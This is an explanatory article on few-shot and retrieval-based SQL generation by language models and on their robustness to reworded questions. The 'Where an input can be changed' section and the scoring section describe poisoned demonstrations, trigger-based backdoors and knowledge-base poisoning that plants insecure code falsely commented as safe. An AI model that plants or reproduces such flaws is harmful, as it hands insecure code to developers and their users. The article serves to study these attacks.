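# Few-shot prompting of code-generating language models: sensitivity to poisoned demonstrations and retrieved examples

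## How a language model writes code from examples in its prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which for many models includes source code, by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the model predicts well what comes next. In few-shot prompting, the user adapts the model to a new task without further training by writing a few worked examples into the prompt, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Each worked example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with the desired output. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations.

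Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, set out the method in its now standard form. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on more than two dozen datasets. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model could process at once. They used the term "in-context learning" for a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. The model may only be recognising a task from its training, and they did not claim that it learns anything new from the prompt.

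Programmers also use few-shot prompting to generate code. It takes few examples and no training run, but whoever supplies the examples has some influence over the code, and the examples may contain mistakes or deliberate alterations.

### A small prompt

The following prompt asks for a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases:

```sql
CREATE TABLE city (name text, state text, population int);

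-- Which state is Toledo in?
SELECT state FROM city WHERE name = 'Toledo';

-- Which cities have more than a million people?
SELECT name FROM city WHERE population > 1000000;

-- Which cities in Ohio have more than 200,000 people?
SELECT
```

The first line is the schema, which describes the table and its columns. Two demonstrations follow, then the new question and the first word of its answer. A correct continuation would be `name FROM city WHERE state = 'Ohio' AND population > 200000;`. Neither demonstration contains that query, so the model has to combine a condition on the state with a condition on the population.

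Published experiments use prompts much like this one. In *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) used the same layout, with three sample rows per table, to test Codex. Codex is a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. On the Spider benchmark, with no demonstrations, it answered 8.3% of the questions correctly when the prompt held only the question, and 67% when the prompt also held the table definitions and sample rows.

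Demonstrations also show the model the conventions of the person who wrote them. When asked for the state with the smallest population, Codex with no demonstrations sorted the states by population and took the top row. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, it wrote a nested query that looked up the minimum first, as the dataset's own queries do, and it renamed every table in the dataset's odd style, such as `STATEalias0`. The two queries give different results when two states tie for the smallest population. Rajkumar and his co-authors picked these cases by hand, so the cases show that demonstrations can have this effect, but not how often they do.

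Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, write the whole procedure as one formula:

$$y' = \underset{y \in \mathcal{Y}}{\arg\max}\; P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}; \theta), \qquad \mathcal{M} = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)\}$$

Here $x$ is the new question, $\mathcal{M}$ the set of $N$ demonstrations (two in the small prompt), $\mathcal{T}$ the schema and $\theta$ the weights. The output $y'$ is the most probable of all possible outputs $\mathcal{Y}$ under the model. Since $\theta$ stays the same between requests, changing $\mathcal{M}$ alone can change the answer to the same question.

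In practice no system searches all of $\mathcal{Y}$. The model writes one token at a time, usually choosing the likeliest token at each step. This shortcut can lower accuracy. On 100 questions about a calendar, Shin and Van Durme (2021), in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*, got 75% accuracy from Codex this way and 86% from a search that kept five partial answers at each step.

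### Semantic parsing and the move to SQL

Semantic parsing is the translation of a sentence into a formal expression that a machine can execute, such as an SQL query. Shin and Van Durme worked with other kinds of expression. In one of their datasets, the question "which meeting has the earliest end time" becomes a nested expression that directs a program to collect the meetings, look up when each one ends and return the one with the smallest value. GPT-3 scored 68% when it wrote such expressions directly and 81% when it wrote a stilted English version for a conventional program to convert. Codex scored 86% either way, so there was less reason to design an intermediate English version for each new task.

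A prompt-based parser is a general language model that does semantic parsing through its prompt alone. A fine-tuned parser is a model trained further on labelled examples of the task.

Text-to-SQL probably became the main test of both because its output is easy to check. A researcher runs the generated query and a reference query, then compares the results. Another likely reason is demand, since many people need answers from a database but cannot write SQL. The field also has shared test sets, and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) traces their growth from small collections on a single subject to much larger ones. GeoQuery has around 880 questions on US geography. Spider has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and BIRD has 12,751 over 95 larger and messier databases. Much of the robustness research uses GeoQuery and a similar collection, Scholar, so the questions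 it tests are easier than those a company's analysts would ask.

According to the survey, the best score on BIRD's test set rose from 40.1% in June 2023 to about 82% in September 2025, compared with 93% for human experts. Many of the strongest systems now train the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the query it generates returns the right result. But Agentar-Scale-SQL, the system that scored 82%, still uses demonstrations, as one of its two query generators works from retrieved examples.

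### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A fine-tuned parser stores its knowledge of the task in its weights, while a prompt-based parser gets that knowledge as text with every request.

Fine-tuning, as Brown and colleagues describe it, typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, plus the computing time to train on them. Variants such as LoRA reduce the computing needed by freezing most of the weights and training small added modules. Prompting needs only a handful of labelled examples, but they take up room in the prompt, and the developer pays to process them again at each request. *SDE-SQL* (2025) lists high cost, no guarantee of privacy and limited flexibility as reasons to fine-tune an open model instead of prompting a closed one through a company's interface.

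Whether prompting or fine-tuning is more accurate depends on how many examples there are. Rajkumar and colleagues used the same examples as demonstrations for Codex and as training data for T5-3B, an older model with 3 billion weights that had already been fine-tuned on Spider. On GeoQuery, Codex was much more accurate with up to 40 examples, but T5 reached 85.7% when trained on all 549. On Scholar, T5 was ahead with no examples and Codex with five or ten. Codex was also very likely far larger than T5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

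Small models can do very well after fine-tuning. On *LLMSQL* (2025), a modernised version of an older benchmark of simple queries, four of them scored above 90%, including a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The 20-billion-weight gpt-oss-20B stayed near 78% despite LoRA training. That experiment kept five demonstrations in the prompt during fine-tuning, so the two methods can be used together. However, Dave and colleagues report that the developers of DAIL-SQL found fine-tuning can make open models less able to benefit from demonstrations.

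Security depends mostly on who can change the task knowledge. An outsider who wants to alter a fine-tuned parser has to get access to the weights or insert bad examples into the training data before training starts. With a prompt-based parser, the outsider only has to change text that goes into the prompt. The change takes effect on the next request, and so does a correction once someone notices the problem.

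### How demonstrations get into the prompt

The simplest approach is to use the same examples for every question. Rajkumar and colleagues chose theirs by grouping the queries in the training data by template and picking one random example from each of the most frequent templates.

A developer can instead select demonstrations by their similarity to the question. Shin and Van Durme kept a pool of 200 or 300 labelled examples per task and put the 20 most similar ones in each prompt, using GPT-3 to measure similarity. Later systems refine how demonstrations are selected. DAIL-SQL masks subject-specific words, so that a question about cities in Ohio can match one about singers in France, and it also compares the skeleton of a draft query with those of the stored queries. DCG-SQL trains its selector to identify demonstrations that raise the probability of the correct query when included in a model's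 prompt.

Retrieval-augmented code generation applies the same idea to a much bigger pool. Software searches a knowledge base, a collection of code or documents that developers often gather from public repositories, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, describe the process in three steps:

$$\mathcal{R}_q = \text{Retrieve}(q, \mathcal{C}, K), \qquad E_q = \text{Rerank}(q, \mathcal{R}_q, k), \qquad y = \text{LLM}(q, E_q)$$

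For a request $q$, the retriever selects a shortlist of $K$ entries from the knowledge base $\mathcal{C}$. A re-ranker then reads the request together with each shortlisted entry and keeps the best $k$. The language model writes its code from the request and those $k$ entries. Some systems leave out the re-ranker.

Retrievers come in two main types. A keyword retriever such as BM25 scores each entry by how often the request's words occur in it. An embedding retriever converts the request and every entry into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and returns the entries whose lists are closest to the request's. If a request mentions "inhabitants", an embedding retriever could well find an entry with the column name `population`, which BM25 would not match to that word.

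When a system selects or retrieves demonstrations, $\mathcal{M}$ in the earlier formula depends on the question. Rewording a question may therefore also change the demonstrations in the prompt, and a bad entry in the knowledge base has no effect until the system retrieves it for some question.

### Where an input can be changed

Rewording the question in the small prompt as "Name the Ohio cities whose population tops 200,000" doesn't change the correct query. A small change like this, made to test whether the output stays correct, is called a perturbation. Zhuo and colleagues tested Codex with rewordings and typing errors. The ordinary user writes the question and normally wants a right answer, so such tests measure reliability more than security, unless an application passes text from strangers to the model.

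The demonstrations are the next place. Turn one sign around in the second pair and it reads:

```sql
-- Which cities have more than a million people?
SELECT name FROM city WHERE population < 1000000;
```

A model that follows this pattern would write a query that lists Ohio's smaller places and runs without an error. If someone made the change on purpose, the example is a poisoned demonstration. A more elaborate version plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Whoever writes the prompt can tamper with the examples in this way, as can colleagues who can edit the template and the supplier of any prompt or example file the developer copied.

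Demonstrations can be faulty even when no attacker has tampered with them. Dave and colleagues describe an audit in which SQL experts checked about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and found errors in 61.1% of them. The reference query was wrong in 52.1% of the examples. A developer who takes demonstrations from that set could easily pick a faulty one.

The knowledge base is open to the largest number of people. If the small prompt got its demonstrations from a collection of public SQL files, someone could publish a file with the reversed sign and wait for it to be collected. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations. In one, the attacker can predict what developers will ask for, perhaps from a project's published requirements or its code reviews. In the other, the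 attacker has no such information and plants flawed code for common programming jobs. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker who can guess at likely tasks but cannot inspect or query the victim's system. With such weak access, the attack succeeds only if the victim collects the file, the retriever ranks it highly, and the model reproduces the flaw.

These changes all differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text the model will process, such as an order to disregard the user's request. The example with the reversed sign is an ordinary example that contains an error but no commands, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing to remove. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the planted code in *CodePoisonRAG* includes comments that falsely declare it safe. Those comments give no orders, but they are meant to influence the model.

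### How the experiments keep score

For questions that someone has reworded or otherwise perturbed, Zhuo and colleagues use three measures. Standard accuracy is the share of the original test questions for which the generated query returns the right result. Perturbation accuracy is the same share on the perturbed questions. Robust accuracy looks only at the questions that the parser answered correctly before the perturbation, and gives the share that it still answers correctly afterwards. (One sentence in their paper describes robust accuracy as counting the questions lost, but their formula counts the ones kept.)

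Take a parser that faces ten questions, first as written and then reworded:

| Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

Its standard accuracy is 8/10, or 80%, and its perturbation accuracy is 7/10, or 70%. Its robust accuracy is 6/8, or 75%, because two of the eight original successes were lost and the gain on question 9 does not count. The drop from 80% to 70% reflects only one of those two losses because the lucky gain on question 9 offsets the other. Robust accuracy can also mislead. A poor parser that answers four questions correctly in both wordings, and no others, has a robust accuracy of 100%.

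All three measures depend on comparing query results, which is an imperfect check. If no city in the table has exactly 200,000 people, `>` and `>=` return the same rows, so a query with the wrong operator passes. Codex's score on Spider fell from 67% to 55.1% under a stricter test, which runs each query on several databases with the same schema. But when Rajkumar and colleagues read 100 of the executable queries that the stricter test had rejected, they found 31 acceptable.

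Attack experiments need other measures, such as attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the output shows what the attacker wanted. Studies define it differently. Gadey and colleagues count a success only if the planted entry reached the prompt and the generated code contains the specific weakness they targeted. They identify weaknesses by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness. Suppose the planted entry reaches the prompt in nine of ten requests, and the weakness appears in seven of those nine outputs and in the output for the remaining request. The attack success rate is then 70%, although 80% of the outputs contain the weakness.

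Lin and colleagues report a vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs judged to contain any security flaw. They also report the share of retrieved examples that were poisoned, which helps to distinguish attacks that failed at retrieval from those where the model did not reproduce the flaw. The vulnerability rate needs a baseline for comparison, because between 18% and 29% of the programs in their tests were judged vulnerable even with nothing planted, depending on the model and the retriever. The judge was itself a language model, and manual checks put its accuracy at 77% to 81%, so a difference of a point or two between conditions may be due entirely to its errors.

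## Experiments that reword the question put to Codex

Zhuo and colleagues ran the first robustness study of a prompt-based parser built on Codex. They tested it on perturbed questions about two databases and varied the number and choice of demonstrations to see whether a better prompt makes the parser less sensitive to wording.

Earlier researchers had shown that rewording questions also causes errors in fine-tuned parsers. A common remedy is adversarial training, which further trains the model on perturbed questions paired with correct answers. Zhuo and colleagues considered this impractical for a model as large as Codex because it would take too much computing power and expert labelling. Putting better examples in the prompt would take far fewer resources, if it worked as a substitute.

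### The model, and what became of it

The experiments used code-davinci-002, a later version of Codex than the August 2021 one Rajkumar and colleagues tested. Zhuo and colleagues say it has 175 billion weights, the same as GPT-3, but OpenAI never published a figure, and Rajkumar and colleagues warn that such numbers are guesses.

OpenAI had offered Codex as a free, limited beta since 2021. In March 2023, it gave users only a few days' notice that it would close general access, though it promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. In the notice, which a user copied into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI directed customers to GPT-3.5-Turbo. General access ended on 23 March, about six weeks before Zhuo and colleagues' paper appeared in a conference's proceedings. Microsoft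 also offered code-davinci-002 through its own cloud service, but scheduled the model's retirement for July 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. Repeating the experiment on the same model is therefore difficult, if it is possible at all.

### Seven ways to change a question

The questions came from GeoQuery and from Scholar, which is about academic publications. Zhuo and colleagues perturbed them in seven ways. Five of these alter individual words, and the other two work on the whole sentence. Applied to the question "Which cities in Ohio have more than 200,000 people?", they could give results like these:

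| Perturbation | Possible result |
| --- | --- |
| Typing errors | Which citeis in Ohio have more than 200,000 poeple? |
| Deleting words | Which cities Ohio have more 200,000 people? |
| Swapping words | Which in cities Ohio have more than 200,000 people? |
| Replacing words | Which towns in Ohio have more than 200,000 residents? |
| Inserting words | Which of the cities in Ohio now have more than 200,000 people? |
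| Rewriting the sentence | Name the Ohio cities whose population tops 200,000. |
| Adding a distraction | Which cities in Ohio have more than 200,000 people? Who is who? |

Several of these operations can easily change what a question means. If the software deletes "Ohio", for example, the original SQL query is no longer the right answer, and Codex would be marked wrong for answering the new question correctly. Zhuo and colleagues therefore ranked candidate versions of each question by their automatically computed similarity to the original, and human experts chose the best of the high-scoring ones.

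Neither step depends on whether Codex gets the new version wrong, so the results are closer to the damage from ordinary variation in wording than to the worst a determined attacker could do, although the paper uses the word "adversarial". An attacker who could try many versions on the model and keep the most harmful would probably do more damage.

### Results without demonstrations

Codex had a standard accuracy of 57.14% on GeoQuery with no demonstrations in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 31.87% on the rewritten questions, but only to 53.85% on those with typing errors. In general, Zhuo and colleagues found Codex most vulnerable to changes to the whole sentence.

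All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 182, so the test set probably had that many. If so, Codex answered 104 of the original questions correctly, 58 of the rewritten ones and 98 of the ones with typing errors. The number of correct answers fell by 46 with rewriting and by six with typing errors.

Rewriting the questions gave Codex a net loss of 46 correct answers out of 182, which is too large to be chance however the individual gains and losses fell. The net loss of six from typing errors could be chance. For example, if Codex lost seven questions and gained one, a standard significance test would not rule out chance at the 5% threshold. These results suggest that typing errors did little or no measurable harm, while rewriting reduced Codex's correct answers by 44%.

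Rewriting unsurprisingly does more damage than typing errors, which usually leave most of the question intact, including most of the words that link it to the database. A rewritten question may use a word that isn't in the schema, so the model has to work out which column it refers to. This step, called schema linking, is a well-known source of errors in text-to-SQL. But rewriting also changes sentence structure, and the GeoQuery results alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

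### Results with up to 50 demonstrations

Zhuo and colleagues then added demonstrations to the prompt, up to a maximum of 50. Accuracy on GeoQuery rose a lot, both for the original questions and for the rewritten ones:

| GeoQuery | No demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard accuracy | 57.14% | 84.62% |
| Accuracy on rewritten questions | 31.87% | 57.27% |
| Points lost to rewriting | 25.27 | 27.35 |
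| Loss as a share of standard accuracy | 44% | 32% |
| Errors on rewritten questions for each error on the originals | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Zhuo and colleagues concluded that more demonstrations make the parser more robust, but whether that is right depends on which measure in the table is used. The loss as a share of standard accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. The loss in percentage points rose slightly, though a two-point change is only about four questions and means little. Rewriting the questions multiplied the number of errors by 1.6 without demonstrations and by 2.8 with 50.

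In the table, 50 demonstrations raised accuracy by about 27 points on the original questions and about 25 points on the rewritten ones. One would expect such similar gains if the demonstrations taught Codex about the database and the style of the expected queries, which helps with any question, but did little to help it handle unfamiliar wording. With 50 demonstrations, Codex did about as well on the rewritten questions as it did on the original ones with none.

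Demonstrations are worth including in such a system because users care about how often they get the right answer. But developers should still expect accuracy on a test set to differ greatly from accuracy on the same questions reworded by other people.

### Perturbed questions as demonstrations

The study also tested a prompt-based version of adversarial training. Zhuo and colleagues took a set of demonstrations and added perturbed versions of the questions, each paired with the correct SQL. In terms of the small prompt from the previous section, the model might see both of these:

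```sql
-- Which cities have more than a million people?
SELECT name FROM city WHERE population > 1000000;

-- Name the cities whose population tops a million.
SELECT name FROM city WHERE population > 1000000;
```

Adding such pairs should help if the model can learn from the prompt that different wordings call for the same query. But it also makes the prompt longer, and more demonstrations tend to raise accuracy whatever their wording. Zhuo and colleagues therefore compared the mixed prompt with one that instead doubled the number of clean demonstrations.

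They concluded that the perturbed examples had a limited effect and that doubling the clean ones was generally a better use of the space. A plausible reason is that rewording a question adds no new SQL, whereas another clean example may contain a table, condition or type of query that the model hasn't seen. Scholar was a partial exception, where adding rewritten questions gave slightly higher robust accuracy than doubling the clean set. Rewritten demonstrations might well help with rewritten test questions in particular, but the difference was small, and robust accuracy is the least reliable of the study's three measures, for reasons given below.

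Zhuo and colleagues perturbed only the wording of questions, and every demonstration in these experiments, clean or perturbed, came with correct SQL. The results show that Codex was sensitive to the wording of questions, but they are not evidence about what happens when someone tampers with the SQL queries in a prompt.

### How the choice of demonstrations matters

Zhuo and colleagues also compared ways of picking the demonstrations, with random sampling as the baseline. One alternative was clustering, which groups the available questions by meaning and takes one from the middle of each group so that the sample covers a wide range. Another used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. A developer can rank the questions by perplexity and take either the most or the least predictable. The study also looked at lexical diversity, which is roughly how varied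 a sample's vocabulary is.

The conclusion was that demonstrations with more complex and varied language made Codex more robust. This fits the idea that the model benefits from examples of more of the ways people might ask about a database. None of these selection strategies uses the new question, so Codex received the same demonstrations before and after the question was reworded. The experiments therefore don't measure any further effect that rewording has in systems that retrieve their demonstrations.

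*Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) is one of two other studies that provide some support for the benefit of variety. It covers cases where the correct output has a structure that appears in none of the available examples. Picking the examples most similar to the question isn't enough in these cases, because no example may be similar enough. Levy and colleagues selected demonstrations that together cover all the pieces of structure the answer needs, and this substantially improved accuracy on three semantic parsing datasets. The result may well apply to GeoQuery as Zhuo and colleagues used it, since their figure of 182 questions matches a standard split of that dataset in which no test question shares its query template with a training question.

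The other study, *Enhancing Few-shot Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), used the same version of Codex. It compared strategies for selecting demonstrations, with one to ten in the prompt, and found that combining similarity to the question with diversity among the examples improved accuracy. Its test sets included two reworded versions of Spider. Spider-Syn replaces words that match the database schema with synonyms, and Spider-Realistic removes explicit mentions of column names.

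Both studies measured either overall accuracy or accuracy on new query structures. Their results make it more plausible that varied demonstrations are a good default, but neither study isolates how such demonstrations affect the accuracy a parser loses when someone rewords a question.

### Problems in the published figures

Some of Zhuo and colleagues' numbers cannot all be right, at least if they describe the same runs. The three measures that they report have a fixed relationship. Let $N$ be the number of test questions, $A$ the set that the parser answers correctly in the original wording, and $B$ the set that it answers correctly after the perturbation. Then:

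$$\underbrace{\frac{|A|}{N}}_{\text{standard}} \times \underbrace{\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{N} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{|B|}{N}}_{\text{perturbation}}$$

The questions that the parser gets right both before and after the perturbation are a subset of those it gets right after the perturbation, so perturbation accuracy cannot be lower than standard accuracy multiplied by robust accuracy. The ten-question example in the previous section is consistent with this limit, since 80% times 75% is 60% and the perturbation accuracy was 70%. But five of the six columns of few-shot results for GeoQuery report a perturbation accuracy below the limit.

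The researchers may have computed the measures from separate runs with different random demonstrations, or from different subsets of the questions. Averaging each measure over several runs could also produce small violations, as could copying errors. The accuracy of 57.27% on rewritten questions doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 182, since 104 would give 57.14% and 105 would give 57.69%. An average or a misprint could explain that too.

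The reported baseline is also inconsistent. Standard accuracy on GeoQuery with 50 random examples is 84.62% in the table that varies the number of demonstrations but 74.18% in the table that compares selection strategies, a difference of 19 questions out of 182. If both figures are correct, the choice of random examples can change accuracy by more than ten points, about as much as many deliberate improvements to a prompt.

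None of this affects the finding that rewording the questions lowers accuracy when the prompt has no demonstrations. That finding doesn't use robust accuracy or randomly drawn examples, and the drop is very large. The finding that demonstrations raise accuracy on the original questions also holds, since even the lower figure of 74.18% is 17 points above the result without demonstrations.

It is much less clear that demonstrations reduce the damage done by rewording. The relative loss of 32% assumes a standard accuracy of 84.62%, but the paper also reports that accuracy as 74.18%. If the lower figure were correct and accuracy on rewritten questions stayed at 57.27%, the loss would be 17 points, or 23%, and the gap would have shrunk in both absolute and relative terms. This calculation mixes numbers from two tables, so it is not a proper estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on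 which standard accuracy is used.

The comparisons between types of demonstration are weaker still. An advantage of less than about ten points for one selection strategy over another could be due to which examples were in the random baseline. The slight advantage of rewritten examples on Scholar shouldn't carry much weight either. The violations in the GeoQuery results cast doubt on how the researchers calculated robust accuracy in general.

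### Similar tests on newer models

Later models are also sensitive to wording, though the evidence comes from different datasets and so doesn't allow a direct comparison with Codex. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, took 1,000 questions from Spider. For each one, they gave a language model the reference query and the database schema and asked it for ten differently worded questions that the query would answer. They then tested several models from 2024:

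| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 | 32% |

The model that reworded the questions could see the schema, so its questions should match the names of tables and columns at least as well as the originals did. Safarzadeh and his co-authors argue that such questions should make the correct query more probable on average, but accuracy fell. If their method works as intended, schema linking can't fully explain the drop, and sentence structure or unfamiliar phrasing must also matter.

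However, some of the new questions ask for less than the originals. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. The reworded version only asks how countries are distributed across continents. A model that returned names and counts without the id would have given a sensible answer, but its result wouldn't match that of the reference query. The paper reports that more than 98% of the rewordings are reliable, based on a similarity score with a cutoff that the researchers set after examining examples. A score like that can easily miss a dropped column, so part of the measured loss is probably due to the test.

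The same concern applies to the Codex experiment, even though human experts chose each perturbed question. It is easier to preserve a question's meaning for a human reader than to preserve every detail that determines the exact rows and columns of the answer.

Such drops may also occur because the models saw the original questions and queries during training, which would make them do unusually well on the exact original wording. Spider, for example, has been public since 2018. Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, tested this on six models, including GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and the two open gpt-oss models. They had GPT-5 write ten versions of each question and ranked the versions by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. On Spider, all six models lost more than 10 to 15 points on the most distant versions. On BIRD, which dates from 2023, accuracy hardly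 changed at any distance. Two benchmarks from 2019 showed losses at the larger distances.

The pattern is consistent with the models having memorised parts of the older benchmarks, but the benchmarks differ in more than age. BIRD's questions are harder and its databases are messier. GPT-5 also saw the correct query when it reworded the questions, so it may have made vague ones clearer, which could have offset some of the harm from unfamiliar wording. Human reviewers who checked a sample of 100 Spider questions judged over 85% of the new versions equivalent to the originals, so up to 15% were not, which is about the same as the number of points lost. The reviewers found no sign that more distant versions were less likely to be equivalent. This is evidence against faulty rewording as the cause of the trend, but a sample this small would reveal only a fairly strong effect.

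If memorisation explains part of the loss on Spider, it might also explain part of Codex's loss on GeoQuery. GeoQuery dates from 1996, and OpenAI trained Codex on code from GitHub, where copies of well-known datasets are common. But Codex got only 57% of the original questions right without demonstrations, and 50 demonstrations raised its accuracy a great deal. A model that had memorised most of the answers would not have needed the demonstrations. It seems more likely that memorisation played a small part, but we can't tell how small from Zhuo and colleagues' design.

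Rewording can also change a query without making it wrong. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten queries for each wording of a question and identified the model's most common query structure, ignoring superficial differences such as spacing and the names given to tables. Rewording changed that structure at least once for 180 of 200 questions with GPT-5-mini, and for 39 with Gemini-3-Pro. For instance, a model may count singers with `COUNT(*)` or with `COUNT(Singer_ID)`. Both return the same number unless some singers have no ID, so a test that only compares results on one database would usually treat them as the same answer.

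The difference between the two models probably overstates how differently they respond to wording. GPT-5-mini also produced the greatest variety of structures when the question stayed the same, averaging 1.9 per question against 0.8 for Gemini-3-Pro (counting questions with no analysable query as zero). When a model's ten attempts are divided among several structures, the most common one can change between batches by chance. Some of those 180 changes would likely have happened even if Zhou and colleagues had repeated the question without rewording it.

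## Prompted parsers and fine-tuned parsers compared

Neither kind of parser is clearly more robust than the other. In *Dr.Spider*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Codex and a fine-tuned parser called PICARD on the same altered questions and databases, and their overall results were almost equal. Codex lost less accuracy when the database changed, and PICARD lost less when the question was reworded.

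The Codex study in the previous section doesn't show whether prompted or fine-tuned parsers are more robust to changes in wording, because Zhuo and colleagues ran no fine-tuned parser on their perturbed questions. They cite three earlier studies in which Codex, given a few demonstrations, was about as accurate on ordinary questions as the best parsers trained on the task. But two parsers that are equally accurate on ordinary questions can still lose very different amounts of accuracy when the wording changes.

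### Older parsers on GeoQuery

*On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives GeoQuery figures for three trained parsers. It defined the three accuracy measures that Zhuo and colleagues later used, and applied them to these parsers. The parsers are older designs than PICARD and learn the task only from its labelled examples (600 for GeoQuery), without starting from a large language model.

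Huang and colleagues perturbed the test questions in six ways, from inserting a single minor word to translating the whole question into another language and back. For the three kinds of change most likely to alter the meaning, they showed each new version to three crowdworkers and kept it only if at least two judged the meaning unchanged. Some of the GeoQuery results for two of the parsers were:

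| Perturbation | Seq2Seq, before and after | Coarse2Fine, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserting a minor word | 85.6% → 80.5% | 87.6% → 85.2% |
| Replacing content words | 85.7% → 65.0% | 87.4% → 70.9% |
| Translating there and back | 85.9% → 48.7% | 86.9% → 56.3% |
| Reordering the sentence | 90.1% → 29.8% | 90.8% → 48.9% |

(The starting accuracy varies because each row covers only the questions with a usable perturbed version. The table omits the third parser, TranX, because two of its GeoQuery results repeat figures from neighbouring cells and look like copying errors.)

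Like Codex, these parsers lost far more accuracy from changes to the whole sentence than from changes to minor words. They lost between 35% and 67% of their accuracy under the two whole-sentence perturbations. When sentences were rewritten, Codex lost 44% with no demonstrations and 32% with 50, so it looks about as robust as the better of the two parsers, or slightly more so.

That comparison is too loose to rely on, though. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference expression exactly, so a parser got no credit for an equivalent expression written differently. Zhuo and colleagues used a more lenient measure, comparing the results of running the queries. The two studies also used different perturbed questions, and probably split GeoQuery into training and test questions differently.

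Huang and colleagues also tried three methods of adversarial training. Two slightly alter the numbers that represent each word during training, and the third adds perturbed versions of a random 20% of the training questions. Adding perturbed questions significantly improved robust accuracy and only slightly affected standard accuracy. This worked better than Zhuo and colleagues' approach of putting perturbed questions in Codex's prompt, which suggests that the remedy doesn't carry over well from training to prompting. However, Huang and colleagues made the extra training questions with the same six operations as the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of rewording absent from the training data.

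### Codex and PICARD on the same test

Dr.Spider is a set of about 15,000 pairs of test cases, each with an original and an altered version, built from the Spider benchmark. It contains 17 kinds of perturbation in three groups:

- Three change the database. They replace column names with synonyms or abbreviations, or store the same information in another form, such as a year of birth instead of an age.
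- Nine reword the question. One replaces a column's name with a synonym, for instance, and another leaves the column out, so that "show the name of teachers aged 32" becomes "which teachers are aged 32".
- Five change the question and the correct query together. If "more than one" becomes "at least one", `>` has to become `>=`. These test whether a parser notices a small change in meaning.

Chang and colleagues' account shows how hard it is to reword questions without changing their meaning. They first asked crowdworkers for 500 rewordings, of which only 270 kept the original meaning. They used those 270 as examples for a language model, OPT, which generated many more. Three people who knew SQL reviewed the output and accepted 63% of it.

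Chang and colleagues' main experiment covers seven parsers trained on Spider's training questions. The best, PICARD, combines T5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, with a feature that matches words in the question to values in the database and a check that prevents invalid SQL. The perturbations cut its average accuracy from 76.6% to 65.9%, a drop of 10.7 percentage points, or 14.0% of the original accuracy. The hardest perturbation, storing the same information in another form, cut PICARD's accuracy from 88.7% to 43.7%, a relative drop of 50.7%.

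An appendix gives the results for Codex on all 17 perturbations:

| What changed | PICARD, before and after | Codex, before and after | PICARD's robust accuracy | Codex's robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 78.9% → 55.0% | 72.6% → 60.7% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Question | 76.0% → 65.0% | 75.3% → 60.8% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| Question and query | 76.3% → 74.0% | 74.6% → 73.1% | 93.3% | 91.6% |
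| All 17 kinds | 76.6% → 65.9% | 74.6% → 64.4% | 83.0% | 81.9% |

The overall figures are too close to rank the two parsers. PICARD has higher robust accuracy, but Codex loses slightly less accuracy, both in points (10.2 against 10.7) and as a share of its starting accuracy (13.7% against 14.0%). The overall average also weights all 17 perturbations equally, and nine of them reword the question, a type of change PICARD handles better. If the three groups of perturbations were weighted equally instead, Codex would lead on robust accuracy by 83.0% to 81.4%.

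The differences between groups are much larger and more informative. Codex had higher robust accuracy than PICARD on all three database perturbations. When Chang and colleagues abbreviated column names, Codex's accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 68.6%, while PICARD's fell from 74.9% to 64.7%. They suggest that the GitHub code in Codex's training data contained many kinds of database, including plenty with abbreviated names.

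PICARD's training may also be part of the explanation. Spider's questions often use nearly the same words as the column names, so a parser trained on Spider can learn to rely on matching words. One of the paper's examples asks about the songs of the youngest singer. After a year-of-birth column replaced the age column, PICARD still wrote a query that sorted by age.

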